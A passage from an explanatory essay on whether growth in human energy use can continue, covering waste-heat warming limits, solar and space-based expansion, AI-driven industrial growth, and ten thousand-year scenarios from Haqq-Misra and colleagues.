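|---|---|---|---|
| Non-solar | 2.2 × 10¹⁶ W | 2290 | 2370 |
| Solar, with perfect black panels | 6.9 × 10¹⁶ W | 2330 | 2430 |

The solar case requires covering about 40% of the planet with panels, so switching to solar power delays the limit by only 40 to 60 years. These dates exclude greenhouse warming, which could itself reach 12°C by about 2300 on the most pessimistic projections.

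Balbi and Lingam assume slower growth, 1% a year, and conclude that a planet like the Earth would become uninhabitable within about 1,000 years. They count from the start of exponential growth, which for humanity they put at about 1800, when the world used 0.7 TW. Warming of 6°C might be enough to cause a collapse of biodiversity, and warming of 42°C would put so much water vapour into the upper atmosphere that the planet would lose its water. At 1% a year, energy use would reach the first threshold about 960 years after 1800 and the second after about 1,180, so "within about 1,000 years" is only approximate. Actual growth has been faster than 1%. Starting from today's 20 TW, growth of 1% a year would reach the two thresholds in about 620 and 840 years.

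Balbi and Lingam also calculate that no civilisation confined to a planet like the Earth could exceed a K of about 0.85 to 0.9. This looks like an arithmetic mistake. A K of 0.9 is 10¹⁵ watts, which would warm the Earth by only 0.6°C, whereas reaching their own 42°C threshold would take 9 × 10¹⁶ watts, or K = 1.10. They may have measured sunlight in multiples of what the Earth receives and left out the conversion to watts.

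All three estimates assume that growth continues at a constant rate, and are best read as reasons why it won't. Mullan and Haqq-Misra acknowledge that their logistic curve never reaches any of these limits. Even if 10 billion people used as much energy as North Americans do now, the waste heat from the total of 100 TW would warm the Earth by only 0.06°C. Waste heat therefore matters only if energy use rises far above what population and present lifestyles imply.

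### Growth in steps

Past growth may be a poor guide to future growth because energy use per person has risen in steps. Cooking fires at least doubled it, and farming and fossil fuels then each raised it roughly fivefold in the societies that adopted them. Between the steps, total energy use grew mostly with population.

World energy use, including food and feed, grew by 0.3% a year from 1500 to 1850. A forecaster in 1850 who extended that rate would have predicted about 87 exajoules for 2000, but the world used 600. So half a century of level energy use per person in rich countries doesn't show that it will stay level permanently.

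Three steps are too few to estimate when the next might come or how large it would be. Another five-fold step would raise the energy use of 10 billion people to about 115 TW, and the waste heat would add 0.07°C of warming. Reaching Type I would take several such steps, or one larger than any in the past.

Wright and colleagues make a more general argument in *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies*. Living things reproduce, so their numbers can grow exponentially until they reach some limit, and intelligent species can use energy to overcome such limits. People irrigate dry land, fertilise poor soil and desalinate seawater, so in principle only energy limits how much food they can grow. If one country stops expanding its energy supply, others need not. Wright and colleagues conclude that growth in energy supply "may be inevitable". They expect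 humanity to hit the Earth's limits within a few centuries, but argue that moving into space would raise those limits.

The strongest part of this argument is that groups differ, and growth stops permanently only if every group's energy use stops growing for good. If 99% of the world's energy use stayed constant and the other 1% grew by 2% a year, the growing part would equal the rest after about 230 years.

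The argument is weaker as a forecast for humanity. Wright and colleagues define intelligent life as life that can overcome shortages by using energy, so their conclusion partly follows from the definition. They chose it because they were deciding what to search for among the stars, and they acknowledge that other kinds of intelligence may exist. People also may not want more energy even if they can get it. Energy use per person levelled off in rich countries without any treaty to limit it, while supplies were still expanding elsewhere.

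### Growth beyond the Earth

Moving energy use into space would avoid the heat limit, because machines there could radiate heat without warming the Earth. Balbi and Lingam include this among the possible futures for a technological species, along with collapse and an end to growth. *Competition for Survival and the Law of Maximum Entropy Production* (2026) also presents radiators in space as a way to avoid the limit. Nachtrieb and Smith report that SpaceX has applied for permission to launch a constellation of AI data centres, and that the application cites progress towards a Type II civilisation as a reason. Smith works for Blue Origin, a rival rocket company, so he too has an interest in energy use moving into space.

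Do the Math calculates that a shell built around the Sun at the Earth's distance to collect the Sun's energy would take as much material as the whole Earth, even if it were only 4 millimetres thick. An array in space around the Earth that caught the 30% of sunlight the planet now reflects would allow only 16 more years of growth at 2.3%. Balbi and Lingam cite estimates that making another planet habitable could take up to 100,000 years, far longer than steady growth would take to overheat the Earth.

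Exponential growth would end even in space. Suppose a civilisation uses all the starlight within a sphere of radius R. Its power is proportional to R³, so for power to grow at a rate r, the radius must grow at r/3. The edge of the sphere then moves outwards at R × r/3, and it can't move faster than light (c). The largest possible radius is therefore

R = 3c / r

At 2% a year this is 150 light years, a tiny part of the galaxy. By Nachtrieb and Smith's figures, growth at that rate would reach this limit in about 2,100 years. Mullan and Haqq-Misra likewise find that 2.6% growth would require humanity to take over the galaxy by the year 4030, which is physically impossible.

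### Industry without workers

The fastest growth forecasts come from researchers who expect machines to replace workers. That would break the link between energy use and population, and any ceiling based on 10 billion people depends on that link. Today, a country that doubles its factories needs more people to run them. If AI could do all mental work, it could design and control robots, and the robots could build more robots, so the size of the workforce would no longer limit production.

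The most developed version is AI Frontiers' *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, where AGI (artificial general intelligence) means AI that can do such work. It uses the US government's tables of what each industry buys from every other to estimate that a fully automated economy would double its physical output about every year, compared with every few decades now. In Forethought's *How fast is post-AGI growth*, an interview about this line of research, the guest adds that competition would make it hard for anyone to hold back.

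One reply is that such an economy still has to build its own energy supply. A solar panel takes energy to manufacture, and its payback time is how long it takes to generate that much energy. *The AI industrial explosion part 4 cheap power* treats payback time as a cap on growth even if everything else is free. If the payback time were one year and half of all energy went into making new panels, energy supply would grow at a rate of 50% a year and double about every 17 months. A reader commenting on *The industrial explosion*, another essay on the subject, similarly argued that its estimate of the fastest possible doubling time was too short for factories that run on solar power.

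This affects how fast energy use could grow, but waste heat and land limit how long the growth could last. If energy use doubled every year from 20 TW, the world would need Murphy's 7,000 TW of solar power in less than nine years and pass 22,000 TW, enough for 12°C of warming, in about ten. An industrial explosion that fast on Earth would have to stop within roughly a decade or use far less energy per unit of output.

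The estimate also depends on robots that can do every job in mining, construction and manufacturing at almost no cost. There is no sign of this yet in total energy use, which grew by only 1.7% in 2025. The computing industry's energy use is growing much faster. According to Axios' *The AI boom tests the limits of growth* (2026), Google's electricity use rose by more than 140% between 2021 and 2025, or about 24% a year, despite gains in efficiency.

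A calculation by Nachtrieb and Smith shows how misleading it can be to extend such rates. They put the growth in electricity demand from AI at 15% a year and calculate that, if world energy use grew that fast, the Earth's surface would reach 100°C in 67 years. This applies AI's growth rate to all the energy the world uses, although by their figures AI took only 1.5% of the world's electricity in 2024, or about 0.05 TW. Starting from there, reaching the same limit would take more than a century of 15% growth, an increase of about eight million-fold, whereas fossil fuel use has grown 1,440-fold in 225 years. Nachtrieb and Smith also list reasons why AI's growth may slow, including higher electricity prices, more efficient computing and a shortage of good training data.

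### Ten scenarios for the next thousand years

In *Projections of Earth's technosphere*, Haqq-Misra, Profitiliotis and Kopparapu (2024) built ten detailed scenarios for a thousand years from now rather than extending any single growth rate. They listed broad options for the economy, politics, society and technology, discarded combinations of options that contradicted each other, and built the scenarios from the rest. Anthropic's Claude, an AI model, drafted arguments for and against each pairing, which the researchers then checked and corrected. The names in the table come from a sequel, *Projections of Earth's technosphere: Luminosity and mass as limits to growth* (2025).

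| Scenario | Population | Power use | K | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Living with the Land | 400 million | 1 TW | 0.60 | Stable |
| Restoration | 4 billion | 10 TW | 0.70 | Stable |
| Golden Age | 10 billion | 25 TW | 0.74 | Stable |
| Out of Eden | 30 billion | 63 TW | 0.78 | Stable |
| Ouroboros | 30 billion before its next collapse | 63 TW | 0.78 | Repeated growth and collapse |
| Big Brother is Watching | 30 billion | 63 TW | 0.78 | 0.12% |
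| Transhumanism | 40 billion | 95 TW | 0.80 | Stable |
| Wild West | 100 billion | 250 TW | 0.84 | 0.26% |
| Sword of Damocles | 200 billion | 630 TW | 0.88 | 0.35% |
| Deus Ex Machina | 200 trillion | 320,000 TW | 1.15 | 0.98% |

Four scenarios keep growing, but only Deus Ex Machina passes Type I. In it, an AI civilisation spreads across the solar system and leaves the Earth to people and nature. The civilisation uses nearly twice the power of all the sunlight reaching the Earth, and it avoids the heat limit only because its machines are off the planet. Moving into space doesn't always mean using much more energy. The civilisation in Out of Eden stretches from Mercury to the edge of the solar wind but uses only about three times as much power as humanity does today.

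Haqq-Misra and colleagues assign no probabilities to their ten scenarios, so the fact that four of them show growth does not mean growth has a 40% chance. They also leave out futures in which humanity dies out.

The scenarios make the strong assumption that everyone uses 75 GJ of energy a year, almost exactly today's average, so their total energy use grows only with population. If energy use per person kept rising by 0.8% a year, as it has since 1965, it would be about 3,000 times higher after a thousand years, and the 10 billion people in Golden Age would use 75,000 TW instead of 25 TW.
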